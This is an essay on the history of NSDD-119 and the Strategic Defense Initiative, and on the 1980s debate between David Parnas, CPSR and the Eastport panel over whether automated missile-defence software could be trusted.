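# NSDD-119, the Strategic Defense Initiative and the dispute over trusting automated control

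## What NSDD-119 ordered and why it depended on automated computing

President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) with National Security Decision Directive 119 (NSDD-119), a three-page order of 6 January 1984. SDI was an American research programme on defence against ballistic missiles, the rockets that would carry warheads between continents in a nuclear war. Its critics called it Star Wars. The directive covered only research and demonstrations, and left any decision to build a defence for later.

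An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and the best chance of destroying it comes in the first few minutes. Officers could not track thousands of objects and assign a weapon to each in that time, so computers would have had to run the battle. That requirement linked SDI to Strategic Computing, a programme to build machine intelligence for military use, which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had drawn up in 1983. The requirement also started the first large public dispute among computer scientists over whether anyone could trust computers with decisions this serious.

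### From the speech to the directive

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Two days later he issued NSDD-85, *Eliminating The Threat From Ballistic Missiles* (1983), which directed officials to define a long-term research programme with the ultimate goal of eliminating the missile threat. It also required them to stay within the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences.

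A second order, the White House's *Study on Eliminating the Threat Posed by Ballistic Missiles* (1983), followed on 18 April and split the work into a study of strategy and a technology plan, both due on 1 October. Reagan told the technologists to consider everything from systems that attack a missile as it rises to systems that intercept the warhead as it falls. They were to judge each approach by how effective it could be, regardless of how soon anyone could deploy it, which favoured ambitious designs.

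James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, chaired the technology study, officially called the Defensive Technologies Study but known to most people as the Fletcher study. More than 50 scientists and engineers worked on it. The detailed reports were secret, but the Pentagon published a summary in April 1984, which is the source for most of what follows about the computing task.

### The seven orders

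NSDD-119, the White House's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), opens by defending the existing policy on the grounds that deterrence through the threat of retaliation had worked so far. Reagan then called the policy's long-term future uncertain and gave two reasons for looking at defence. New technology might make it possible, and the Soviet Union might be preparing a "breakout" from the ABM Treaty, which would leave it with a working defence while the United States had none. He thought this would expose America and its allies to nuclear blackmail.

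The first of the seven orders set up a comprehensive programme to develop and demonstrate the key technologies, with the Fletcher study's technology plan as its general guide. Reagan gave the work to the Department of Defense and asked the Secretary of Defense to create a special management structure under a programme manager who would report directly to the Secretary. The department created this structure in 1984 as the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO).

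Reagan put the main emphasis on weapons that destroy missiles without a nuclear explosion. Research on defensive weapons that used nuclear devices would continue as a hedge against a Soviet breakout, and the programme had to keep open the option of fielding a limited defence early if that breakout came. The remaining orders dealt with coordination, further study of the political and military implications, and closer intelligence on Soviet missiles and missile defences. Reagan also wanted public statements about the programme to be "low key" and the 1985 budget to present it as a prudent way of carrying out the Fletcher study's recommendations.

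The stated aim had also become more modest. In NSDD-85 Reagan wanted to eliminate the threat from missiles, but in NSDD-119 he wanted to show that defences could enhance deterrence and so reduce the risk of war. This change affected how good the computing had to be. To make missiles obsolete, a defence has to stop nearly all of them, but it might strengthen deterrence even with some serious flaws, as long as it leaves an attacker unsure of success. Officials never quite chose between the two aims. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, mentioned both in his letter introducing the published summary of the Fletcher study.

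Although NSDD-119 does not use the words "computer" or "software", its first order required computing because Fletcher's team had made battle management one of the main areas of its plan.

### The battle-management task

Battle management is the computing that tracks targets, tells warheads from decoys, assigns weapons and judges whether they hit. It is difficult because of how a missile flies. In the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the missile's engines burn brightly enough for sensors in orbit to detect. A small platform called the bus then detaches and releases warheads and decoys onto different paths. In the midcourse phase, these coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. They then fall back into the atmosphere, where drag helps separate light decoys from heavy warheads, but the defence may have as little as 40 seconds left.

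According to *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the Department of Defense's published summary, the team considered attacks ranging from fewer than 100 missiles to more than 3,000. In the largest, the missiles would be launched together and carry over 30,000 warheads. Each future missile might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys. At that rate, a full attack would put hundreds of thousands of objects into space. Destroying a missile during boost would spare the later defences a hundred or more of these objects, so interception would be most valuable in the phase that allows the least time for it.

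Fletcher's team proposed a defence in layers. If each of three layers lets through 10 per cent of the warheads that reach it, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, get past all three. The team expected this to cost less than a single layer that was 99.9 per cent effective. Against 30,000 warheads, it would still mean about 30 explosions. The calculation also assumes that a failure in one layer does not make failure in the next more likely, which is a strong assumption if the layers share data or contain the same programming error.

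The computers' work would go roughly like this:

- Sensors survey the battle, and processors filter the raw data to reduce its volume.
- The system opens a file on every object it cannot quickly dismiss as harmless, recording its size, its path and any evidence of what it is. It has to keep up this "birth-to-death" track as the object passes from one sensor to the next.
- It assigns sensors and weapons to targets within preset rules of engagement. To do this it projects the present situation forward and picks the course that does best on some measure, such as the number of targets destroyed.
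- It repeats the assignment whenever the situation changes significantly, including when the enemy destroys part of the defence.
- It hands surviving objects over to the next layer and reports to the authorities outside the system.

Each layer would be partly autonomous, with its own processors, sensors and rules. The team estimated that the software would take about 10 million lines of code, which would have to run "reliably, safely, and predictably" on hardware that nobody could service for ten years. They predicted, "Developing hardware will not be as difficult as developing appropriate software." They also listed tools for writing battle-management software among a few critical problems that would probably need ten to twenty years of research. The Department of Defense summary nevertheless ends optimistically, predicting that the command and communications facilities would "in all likelihood"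 become available.

### The tie to Strategic Computing

*Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for its new programme, is dated 28 October, ten weeks before Reagan's directive. It describes defence against nuclear missiles as an "extremely stressing example" of a general military problem. Such a system would have to react so quickly that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely, yet the factors behind its decisions would be highly complex and unpredictable.

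The planners did not think existing software could handle the unpredictable part, and they cited a recent case. A computer-controlled radar was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. Enemy pilots, whose own side had the same radar, approached in groups of four and then split off in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not install it themselves. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write a solution and send it out by air. This took several days even as a crash effort, while a missile defence would have only minutes to act.

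DARPA's proposed remedy was the expert system, a program that applies rules of thumb collected from human experts. The rules are stored separately from the rest of the program, so people can change them quickly when circumstances change. The agency expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years, beginning with $50 million in 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. The money would pay for faster machines and chips, for research on vision, speech and language, and for three military demonstrations.

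The three were a vehicle that could drive itself across country, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system for the commander of a naval carrier group. None was a missile defence, although DARPA called the third "battle management". The naval system would display the positions of both sides, suggest what the enemy intended, propose courses of action, simulate their outcomes and explain its reasoning. The commander would then choose, and the system would write up and distribute the plan. The planners estimated that it would need 20,000 rules and a speed of 10 billion instructions a second, when the most powerful conventional machines managed 30 to 40 million. Missile defence comes up again only at the end of the naval section, alongside logistics and Army operations, as something the same technology might support.

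The two battle managers shared a name and some hardware needs, but the naval system left the decision to an officer, and the boost phase of a missile attack might be too short for an officer to decide. This difference later mattered most in the public debate.

In December 1984 a task force of outside advisers to the Pentagon completed a report that connected the programmes more closely. The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) listed ballistic missile defence among the seven uses of the new computing that offered the greatest military benefit. The endorsement looks weaker because the appendix on missile defence, by Duane Adams and William Perry, a future Secretary of Defense, carries a notice that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole group. Adams was well placed to compare the two programmes because he had been deputy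 director of DARPA's computing office while Strategic Computing took shape and had served on the Fletcher study's battle-management panel.

Perry and Adams concluded that neither programme drove the other. The computing that DARPA already planned for other purposes would cover most of what a missile defence needed, and the feasibility of the defence would depend on other things, such as beam weapons, sensors, countermeasures and cost. They also doubted that its core functions required artificial intelligence. Programmers would understand tracking and weapon assignment well enough to write conventional algorithms, which would run faster, and speed was critical. They thought machine intelligence could help with peripheral tasks, such as assessing a developing crisis, telling decoys from warheads by watching the bus release them, or diagnosing faults in satellites that no technician could reach.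 They were more worried about the software, which they called "the China Wall of the software world", and warned that with existing tools it could take as long to build as the Great Wall.

### Was Strategic Computing a front for SDI?

Many people at the time believed that DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was connected to SDI. The historians Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace the suspicion to the programmes' timing, their similar names and their shared ties to DARPA, which housed part of SDI at the start and whose director, Robert Cooper, had named SDI. Some critics thought the Pentagon was hiding part of SDI's cost in the computing budget. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an association founded over the role of computers in nuclear war, objected to both programmes.

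The dates count against the theory, because Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, was already circulating versions of the plan in September 1982, six months before Reagan's speech. Kahn wanted to strengthen the country's base of computer research, while Cooper wanted applications that would win support from generals and members of Congress. In Congress, Cooper promoted the programme largely by appealing to fear of Japan, whose government had announced its own "Fifth Generation" computer project. The programme's name did mislead people. The Defense Science Board task force noted that most of the applications in the plan were for tactical warfare, "as may not be evident from this title".

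Money also moved in the opposite direction from what a front would require. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper and DeLauer both doubted that SDI could work and feared that it would drain resources from better programmes. The White House sensed this hostility, which helps to explain why it placed the new organisation, SDIO, outside the existing agencies. Cooper then transferred DARPA's missile-defence research to SDIO. He told Congress that this was "one of the most spectacular transitions of technology in DARPA history". Ten years later he told the historians that he had "dumped" as many of those technologies there as he could.

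One of the transfers did affect Strategic Computing. DARPA's plan called for gallium arsenide chips, which are fast and resist radiation, to process signals in space. Cooper gave the gallium arsenide work to SDI, partly to get rid of an expensive commitment to build a pilot production line with Rockwell. He later regretted the transfer.

How much existing work SDI absorbed is less certain. It certainly included some older projects, and Clarence Robinson, in *Is Strategic Defense Criticism Obsolete?*, points to particle-beam work that the Navy and the Army had begun in the mid-1970s. Roland and Shiman, citing a 1994 interview with Cooper, report that existing research from across the government came to $1.6 billion and that the administration added $400 million of new money to pass the $2 billion mark. These figures do not match the budget for fiscal year 1985, in which the administration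 asked for $1,777 million for SDI and Congress allowed $1,400 million. Cooper may have counted the money differently, but his general point that SDI began mostly as a regrouping of existing projects does not depend on the exact sum.

Roland and Shiman's account of two separate programmes is the better supported one, though it rests in part on the memories of officials who had reason to keep their distance from SDI. They add that the two programmes converged somewhat in later years. The suspicious critics were right about the technical connection. SDI needed fast, radiation-proof processors and a very large body of dependable software, and DARPA was paying for research on the processors and some of the software.

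### Could a president decide in time?

Human control came up in the Senate on 25 April 1984, when Cooper testified before the Foreign Relations Committee with other administration witnesses. Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joseph Biden of Delaware asked him how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire if the defence were to strike Soviet missiles in their boost phase. They also asked whether anyone could realistically notify the president and get an informed decision back.

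Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical and grew irritated as the senators kept pressing. According to Roland and Shiman, who draw on the printed record of the hearing, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and suggested that Biden was turning the session into a "carnival". Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you". Cooper was publicly defending a project he privately distrusted. CPSR's members concluded from the exchange that they did not want Strategic Computing in his hands either.

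Nobody had designed the system yet, but planners at Cooper's own agency had answered the question in outline six months before, when they wrote of almost complete reliance on automation. That December, Perry and Adams were more exact. They wrote in their appendix to the Defense Science Board report that the defence would have to respond within seconds and that its computers, "once enabled", must be able to operate without human intervention. They also saw little opportunity for national leaders to weigh their options during the boost phase. Under this design, a president could still decide whether to switch the system on and could approve its rules of engagement in advance, but the software would determine when to fire. Perry and Adams added that engineers would never be able to check the complete system fully once it was deployed, so confidence in it would have to come largely from simulation.

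## The case that the software could never be trusted: Parnas and CPSR

Unlike Perry and Adams, the members of CPSR were not prepared to rely on simulation for a defence that engineers could never fully check. CPSR began in October 1981 as a discussion group on the internal message system of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. According to SNAC's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, an archival record, the group held an organisational meeting in June 1982 and incorporated in March 1983, the month of Reagan's speech.

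CPSR is therefore older than both SDI and Strategic Computing, and its first concern was that a computer fault might start a nuclear war. There were grounds for this concern, as the early-warning system of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, had several times wrongly indicated that Soviet missiles were on their way (Borning 1987).

Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace CPSR's approach to Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members used their standing as doctors to campaign against nuclear war. CPSR's members likewise spoke as experts on what computers could and could not do. Some had first-hand experience of military computing, including co-founder Severo Ornstein, who had worked on SAGE, an early computerised air-defence system.

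### The objection to Strategic Computing

In 1984 Ornstein and two other leaders of CPSR, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an article against Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Finn and DuPont quote its central claim: "like all computer systems, artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". The three called this a fundamental limit on reliability and concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions whose consequences could be devastating.

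This contradicted DARPA's hope that expert systems would cope with the surprises of battle. People can write an expert system's rules only for situations that someone has thought of. Adding rules would cover more situations but still leave some out. Being able to change the rules quickly helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

The argument is incomplete, because people also act wrongly in situations they did not foresee. It must also claim that a human would do better, or could at least step in when the machine went wrong. In the boost phase there might be no time for a human to step in, the point the senators had pressed on Cooper in April 1984.

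CPSR's members disagreed about whether to argue on moral and political grounds that building these systems was wrong, or only on technical grounds that they would not work. Suchman led discussions of the question. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, and the group mostly kept to them in public. These arguments gave CPSR an authority that other peace groups lacked, but a technical objection gives nobody a reason to refuse a weapon once engineers make it work. The 1984 article combined the two approaches, using a technical premise about reliability to support a moral conclusion about which decisions to keep from machines.

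CPSR also advised on and endorsed a lawsuit that Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, filed against the Secretary of Defense in February 1984. Johnson argued that a standing ability to launch nuclear missiles on an electronic warning, before anyone had confirmed an attack, unconstitutionally delegated Congress's power to declare war. Neumann (1985) published an account of the suit in the electronic digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*.

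CPSR brought the same worry to SDI, which its speakers described as "an armed early warning system". An officer could doubt a false alarm from the existing system, but an automated defence might fire its weapons in response to one. The speakers also said that the software would be too large and complex to trust and that nobody could test it.

By the summer of 1985 others were making this case in print. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* lists an article for *The Atlantic* that June, which he believes was the first in a popular magazine to explain SDI's software problem. But the critic who got the most newspaper attention came from inside the programme.

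### Parnas and the panel

David Parnas was a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and an American citizen with secret military clearances. He began working for the Navy in 1971, when he reviewed a new computer design. He told an interviewer that he found the design "incredibly inept" and spent several years helping to kill it (Parnas, 1987, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*). He later led a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon-delivery software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft.

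In May 1985 SDIO invited Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which became known as the Eastport group. Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, describes its task as recommending research that would solve the computing problems of a space-based defence. Members received $1,000 a day. Mohr (1985), in the *New York Times* report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, gives the number of members as nine, while the *Los Angeles Times*' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* gives it as ten.

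Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985, after one meeting of the panel and about two weeks spent writing down the problems. He was the first scientist working for SDIO known to have resigned. He sent eight short essays, totaling 17 pages, with his resignation letter. In the letter, he said that he had watched "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the first sessions, and that some speakers could not hide their delight at the endless technical challenges.

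Commander James Offutt, the SDIO official who received the letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable enough. He said the panel's job was to find new ones, and he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. By September the essays were in the files of Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff, according to the folder list in the Ronald Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985).

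### Why software is harder to trust than a bridge

The essays appeared in two journals that autumn and winter. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, starts by asking why engineers deliver reliable bridges and amplifiers but unreliable programs. He explains the difference mathematically and does not think programmers are simply worse at their jobs.

Most traditional engineering products are described by continuous functions, which means that a small change in input causes only a small change in output. If a beam holds ten tonnes and also holds twelve, an engineer can be confident that it holds eleven, so a few tests and some calculation cover a range of loads.

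Software has no such continuity. At any moment a program is in one of a finite number of states, each defined by the complete set of values the program holds. Changing a single value can send the program down a different path with an entirely different result. A program that correctly handles both ten and twelve targets may fail with eleven, so a successful test proves little about the cases next to it.

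Engineers could make up for this by testing every state, and they did so when digital devices were small. Computer chips have vastly more states but consist of many copies of a few small circuits, so engineers can exhaustively test one copy of each circuit and rely on the others having the same design. Programs rarely have this kind of repetition.

An example, which is not Parnas's own, shows the scale of the testing problem. Suppose a program's behaviour depends on 50 independent yes/no conditions, such as whether a given sensor is working. These conditions can combine in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 36 years. With ten more conditions, it would take more than 36,000 years.

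Nobody tests this way, because many conditions do not affect one another and a well-organised program can be taken a piece at a time. Parnas agreed that dividing a program into small modules helps, but he thought surprises would still come from interactions between modules, which are too numerous for anyone to keep in mind. He also considered formal logic, the branch of mathematics that can handle discontinuous functions, but in 1985 the logical expressions describing a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

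### Six features of battle management

All large programs have these problems, and people use large programs anyway. The second essay therefore lists six features that would make SDI's software worse than the rest:

1. *Unknown targets.* Nobody could be sure before the battle how enemy missiles and decoys would behave. Programmers have to make assumptions about targets when they decide how often a sensor takes a reading, how to filter out noise and how to recognise a warhead. An enemy who changes the targets on the day can make those assumptions false.
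2. *An unpredictable network.* The enemy would be attacking the sensors, computers and communication links, so nobody could say which of them would be working. Parnas had seen software survive the loss of components only where past experience had shown which failures to expect, where failures were rare and independent, where the system had spare capacity and where a missed deadline did no lasting harm. A missile defence would meet none of these conditions.
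3. *No realistic test.* After even a minor change to an aircraft's software, the armed forces test it on the ground and then in flights that come close to battle conditions. Errors still turn up in combat. SDI's software would get no equivalent of the flights.
4. *No time for repair.* Military software becomes reliable because people fix it in use. The Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile attack might be over in 30 minutes.
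5. *Hard deadlines.* An aiming instruction that arrives late is useless. Programmers usually guarantee punctuality by working out the heaviest possible load and building a schedule around it. Here they could not know how many targets there would be or how many computers would survive to track them, so they could not work out the worst case.
6. *Unprecedented size.* The software would have to join many sensors and weapons, each with a large program of its own that its makers could alter separately. Some of these did not exist yet, and their designs would keep changing for years after deployment.

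The last feature, the software's size, got a great deal of attention, partly because of the Fletcher study's estimate of ten million lines of code. But Parnas explicitly said his argument was independent of size, as Bowyer (2002) notes in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide to teaching the dispute to engineering students. Bowyer reduces the case to three premises: nobody can know the specification (an exact statement of what the program must do), because it depends on an intelligent enemy; nobody can test the software realistically; and nobody can repair it during an attack.

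Of these, the testing premise is the weakest on its own. Martin Moore, a software analyst who had written most of the central program for destroying stray missiles at Cape Canaveral, pointed out in Neumann's digest that nobody could fully test that system either, since a full test would mean blowing up a missile on purpose. A mistake could cost thousands of lives, yet Moore judged the risk acceptably low. The comparison is fair up to a point, but the engineers at Cape Canaveral knew the missiles they might have to destroy, and those missiles were not trying to fool them. Parnas's argument depends heavily on the presence of an enemy. Offutt's confidence in simulation is hard to share for the same reason, since designers can simulate only the attacks they have imagined.

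### Whether better methods would help

Offutt had said the panel's purpose was to find new methods, and four of the essays discuss candidates. A fifth describes the ordinary method, which Parnas called thinking like a computer. Programmers write down what the machine should do first, then next, and so on. This fails for large programs that do many things at once, because there are too many possible sequences to remember. The industry coped by trial and error, releasing a program when new errors were being found at a rate slow enough for managers to accept.

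Parnas had spent his career on the first alternative, better software engineering. The A-7 project began in 1977, when two Navy laboratories asked him to show that academic methods would work on a real military program. The methods included complete written requirements, modules that hide their internal details from one another and a formal specification for each module. The Navy expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. By then it had shown that much of what academics proposed was possible, but not yet that the resulting code was reliable and fast enough. Parnas concluded that the methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they work best for people who have built something similar before. Nobody had built anything similar to SDI. He wrote that he could not build it even with unlimited resources, and he did not expect 20 years of research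 to change that.

Artificial intelligence was the candidate with the most enthusiastic supporters. Major Simon Worden of the SDI office had said that AI systems would write the software and that debugging it "would have to be AI too". Parnas replied that people used the term for two different things:

- *AI-1* is the use of computers for any problem that once required human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind, but it consisted of ordinary science applied to one problem at a time, with no common technique that SDI could borrow.
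- *AI-2* is the rule-based method of expert systems. He considered this dangerous. The experts' rules turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and programmers patch them by adding a rule whenever a case goes wrong, until nobody can predict what the program will do.

The expert system that everyone cited as a success chose components for VAX computers, but Parnas had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare. He also asked which experts SDI would copy, since no human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

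With automatic programming, people would write a specification and the computer would produce the program. Parnas had heard this promise throughout his career. In the 1940s the term meant a machine that punched the right holes in paper tape, and later it meant languages such as FORTRAN. He argued that if the specification spells out the steps, writing it is still programming. If it states only the desired result, the resulting program is usually far too slow to meet hard deadlines. People also make mistakes in specifications, and for SDI they lacked the information to write one they could trust.

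That last objection also applies to program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neat mathematical tasks, while the Fletcher study's estimate was at least 20,000 times larger. Techniques for verifying programs that ran side by side on several computers were less developed, and there were none for proving that a program would give correct answers after unknown damage to its hardware. Research might ease all of these limits, but even a perfect proof would only show that the software met its specification, and the specification might be wrong.

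SDIO's own advisers accepted much of this. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel in August 1985, reported in Neumann's digest that the panel's members agreed that present techniques could not produce the software in the Fletcher study. They also agreed that AI, automatic programming and verification together would not solve the problem, and they hoped to change the problem instead.

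Some colleagues told Parnas that they knew the software was impossible but wanted the programme to continue because it would pay for good research. Parnas replied in his eighth essay that the Pentagon spent research money badly because the officials who chose projects could not judge them. He also said that nobody on the panel had ever built battle-management software and that every member stood to profit if SDI continued. His technical argument does not depend on this complaint about incentives.

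### A claim about confidence

In August 1985 John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected that no accepted principle of computer science could show that a mathematically possible program was impossible to write and debug. He thought the critics were exaggerating their authority to support a cause they favoured for other reasons. Parnas answered that McCarthy had not read the essays. Parnas wrote that his own position was "much weaker and safer", namely that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged".

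Parnas allowed that a team might write software that would stop an attack, but he argued that nobody could tell beforehand whether it contained a fatal error. Software is trustworthy in this sense if people have good grounds to expect it to work before they need it. Bowyer reports that at a public debate in 1985, Parnas compared this kind of confidence to a driver's confidence that the car will start. Drivers have it because the car has started many times before.

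Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country that could not trust its defence could not give up deterrence, so Reagan's goal of ending the fear of nuclear weapons would fail even if the software happened to be sound. This is a strong objection to the aim of the March 1983 speech, but it has less force against NSDD-119's more modest aim of strengthening deterrence, which even a doubtful defence might serve.

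McCarthy's misreading is easy to understand, because Parnas did not always put his argument so carefully. When Parnas introduced the essays, he said that many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built", and he called the software "unattainable".

McCarthy was also partly right about authority. The mathematics of discontinuous functions explains why programs are hard to analyze, but it does not prove that no amount of evidence could justify trusting one. Parnas relied on his long experience for that claim. Peter Karp, writing from Stanford, defended this as reasonable because the question was how likely experienced professionals thought success was, and they were among the best people to ask. According to *Speaking as scientists*, a comparison of physicists and computer professionals in the same controversy, the physicists reached some consensus by appealing to natural laws,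 while the computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice.

Parnas testified before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 3 December 1985. Gordon (1985) reports in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* that Parnas told the senators the United States could never be confident that the software would work, whether the design was centralised or decentralised. Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories replied that the telephone network was more reliable than its individual parts and that a large system could make up for errors. Parnas said that the telephone network had been heavily used for years and that no enemy was trying to make it fail. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel Parnas had left, testified that engineers could build adequate software without any breakthrough.

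### Where Parnas and CPSR differed

CPSR circulated the essays and treated Parnas as an ally, but its reasons for opposing SDI differed from his. Parnas wrote in 1985 that he had no general objection to weapons or military research, and that his conclusions came from "characteristics peculiar to this particular effort". By that reasoning, a weapon was acceptable if engineers could test it in realistic conditions and correct it in service, as they did with the A-7's software.

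Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made a broader argument. If an AI system may always meet a situation its designers did not foresee, then testing reduces the danger without removing it, and the system should not make a devastating decision however well it has performed. Some CPSR members also opposed all military funding of computer science. Parnas had relied on such funding for years and objected mainly to how the Pentagon spent it.

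Parnas moved closer to them over the next two years. In the 1987 interview he said that he wanted no more contracts with the American military and would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. He was surprised that he had not lost his existing military contracts. He still did not rule out working on other weapons, and thought it legitimate to develop precise ones that spared civilians. He also complained that the peace movement "just talks to and congratulates itself".

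## The case that reliable software was within reach: the Eastport group and its allies

The panel that Parnas left in June 1985 reported to SDIO in December. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), lists eight members. Four were academic computer scientists: Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California (the chairman), Richard Lipton of Princeton, Charles Seitz of Caltech and Alan Smith of Berkeley. The others were two scientific officers from the Office of Naval Research, an engineer from the company ESL and a retired Air Force general. The group met for 17 days over the summer, and between meetings its members visited contractors and ran small computer simulations.

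The Eastport group concluded that both the computers and the battle-management software could be built with technology obtainable "within the next several years". It wrote that a "trustworthy" defence could be built, which Parnas denied. But it called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem".

At least one member, Seitz, had started out undecided. In July he told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced the project was "either feasible or infeasible". Jim Horning spent a day with the panel and wrote an account that Neumann published in *RISKS-1.2* (1985). He found Seitz handing out and praising a paper by two of SDI's critics. Seitz and Richard Lau told Horning that they would not be satisfied with a report that failed to answer the critics. This doesn't refute Parnas's complaint that every member stood to profit from SDI, but it suggests that they took his objections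 seriously.

In its report, the panel conceded a good deal to Parnas. It expected software of this size to contain errors and foresaw no breakthrough that would let anyone write ten million lines without them. It also complained that many of the Pentagon's biggest software contractors were decades behind the state of the art. Its optimism therefore rested on simplifying the software's task rather than on better programming.

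### The condition

Early in 1985 SDIO had paid for ten studies of how to arrange the whole defence. The contractors who presented their work to the panel had designed the defence around the sensors and weapons and left the software to be added later. The panel called this the "appliqué approach", a phrase from the Fletcher study, which had warned against it. The contractors expected battle management to cost less than 5 per cent of the total and so assumed it could not affect the design much.

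The panel judged that most of these designs had enough sensors and weapons but were not feasible, because they needed software that was too complicated to write and too hard to test. It said the same of the model design in the Fletcher study. The panel found that a defence could work if SDIO designed it around the software from the start and accepted some waste of weapons in return, but it did not find that SDI as then planned would work.

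### A chain of command in orbit

In the Fletcher study's model, every sensor and weapon had all the information that might matter to it, drawn from a shared file on every object in the sky. This is very hard to achieve when the computers are thousands of kilometres apart, because each must hold the same up-to-date copy of the file. Bowyer notes that some of the audience laughed when the moderator of a debate at MIT that autumn mentioned a "consistent distributed database".

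The panel thought the defence could do without a consistent set of records. A bank needs one because a single lost transaction makes every later balance wrong, but a weapon satellite that loses its records can build new ones from the next sensor readings. It also has little use for details of missiles beyond its range.

The panel proposed organizing the system as a tree, like a military chain of command. Satellites near one another would form a "battle group", whose membership would change as their orbits carried them apart. Each group would track and shoot at the missiles in its own area, send condensed reports up the tree and receive general orders from above.

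This works because missiles are slow compared with radio signals, so the wider the area to be coordinated, the more time there is to do it. Sensors a few hundred kilometres above a launch site might need to combine their measurements every hundredth of a second, while the national command would need a new summary only about once a second.

With loose coordination, two satellites may fire at the same missile. The panel ran simulations of the boost phase in which each platform chose its targets using only its own sensors, and found that the defence needed about 20 per cent more shots than a perfectly coordinated one. The panel thought the extra shots well worthwhile, because SDIO could always buy more weapons, but no amount of money would produce software that was too complex for anyone to write.

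The panel still wanted some coordination in the midcourse phase. Detecting that too many warheads are heading for one region, and would overwhelm its last line of defence, takes information from a wide area. The panel admitted that this coordination would be difficult to test directly.

The panel also denied that independent groups would mean less human control. Designers could make permission to fire as hard to obtain for one group as for the whole system, and commanders could arm only some of the groups.

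### From tests of the parts to trust in the whole

Nobody could fully test the defence, but the panel pointed out that nobody had fully tested America's nuclear missile force either. Planners trusted the missiles because one failure does not generally cause another. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, they can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to work in a war. The panel wanted battle groups independent enough for planners to estimate the defence's reliability in the same way.

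Suppose there are 50 groups, each with an 80 per cent chance of working. On average 40 will work. If the groups fail independently of one another, the number that work will be between 34 and 46 about 98 per cent of the time, and the chance that 30 or fewer work is below one in a thousand. Because the number of failures is this predictable, a commander can plan for them by adding more groups.

Now suppose that all 50 groups share one fault, and that the conditions of an attack have a 20 per cent chance of triggering it. An average of 40 would still work, but either all 50 would work or none would, so one time in five the country would have no defence. Adding more groups would not help. Testing a single group repeatedly would not distinguish the two cases, because it would work about 80 per cent of the time in both.

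Martin Moore, the software analyst who had worked on the Cape Canaveral safety system, had made a similar calculation that September, after the MIT researcher Herbert Lin objected that failures would probably be linked. Moore considered 100 platforms facing a problem that had already defeated one of them, such as a new trick for hiding missiles (Neumann 1985, *RISKS-1.10*). If the problem had a 70 per cent chance of defeating each of the others, there was only about an even chance that 30 or more would respond correctly. At 90 per cent, there was about an even chance that 10 or more would. Moore said he had no idea how common such failures would be compared with independent ones.

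The panel relied mainly on diversity to protect against shared faults. Different companies would build different groups with their own hardware and software, so an error in one was unlikely to appear in the rest. The panel also recommended research on having several teams write the same program and letting the computers compare the answers. But it noted that this technique would be much less useful if programmers tended to make the same mistakes, and asked SDIO to find out whether they did.

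Independence only helps engineers infer how the whole system would perform from how its parts perform, and they still have to test the parts. The figure of 16 hits in 20 comes from real flights, but a battle group could never be tested against a real Soviet attack, so the panel relied on simulation. It wanted several separate simulators, able to run thousands of different battles, whose results could be checked against one another. It also wanted "red teams" to invent attacks that would beat the defence, and it proposed "in-line" tests, in which engineers would feed artificial sensor data to satellites already in orbit and watch how they reacted.

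In-line testing partly answers Parnas's complaint that SDI would have no equivalent of a test flight. It would run the actual software on the actual machines, and engineers could repeat it after every change. But the test data would still describe an attack that someone on the American side had thought of. The panel said that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace ordinary testing, and only if it was more thorough than any done before.

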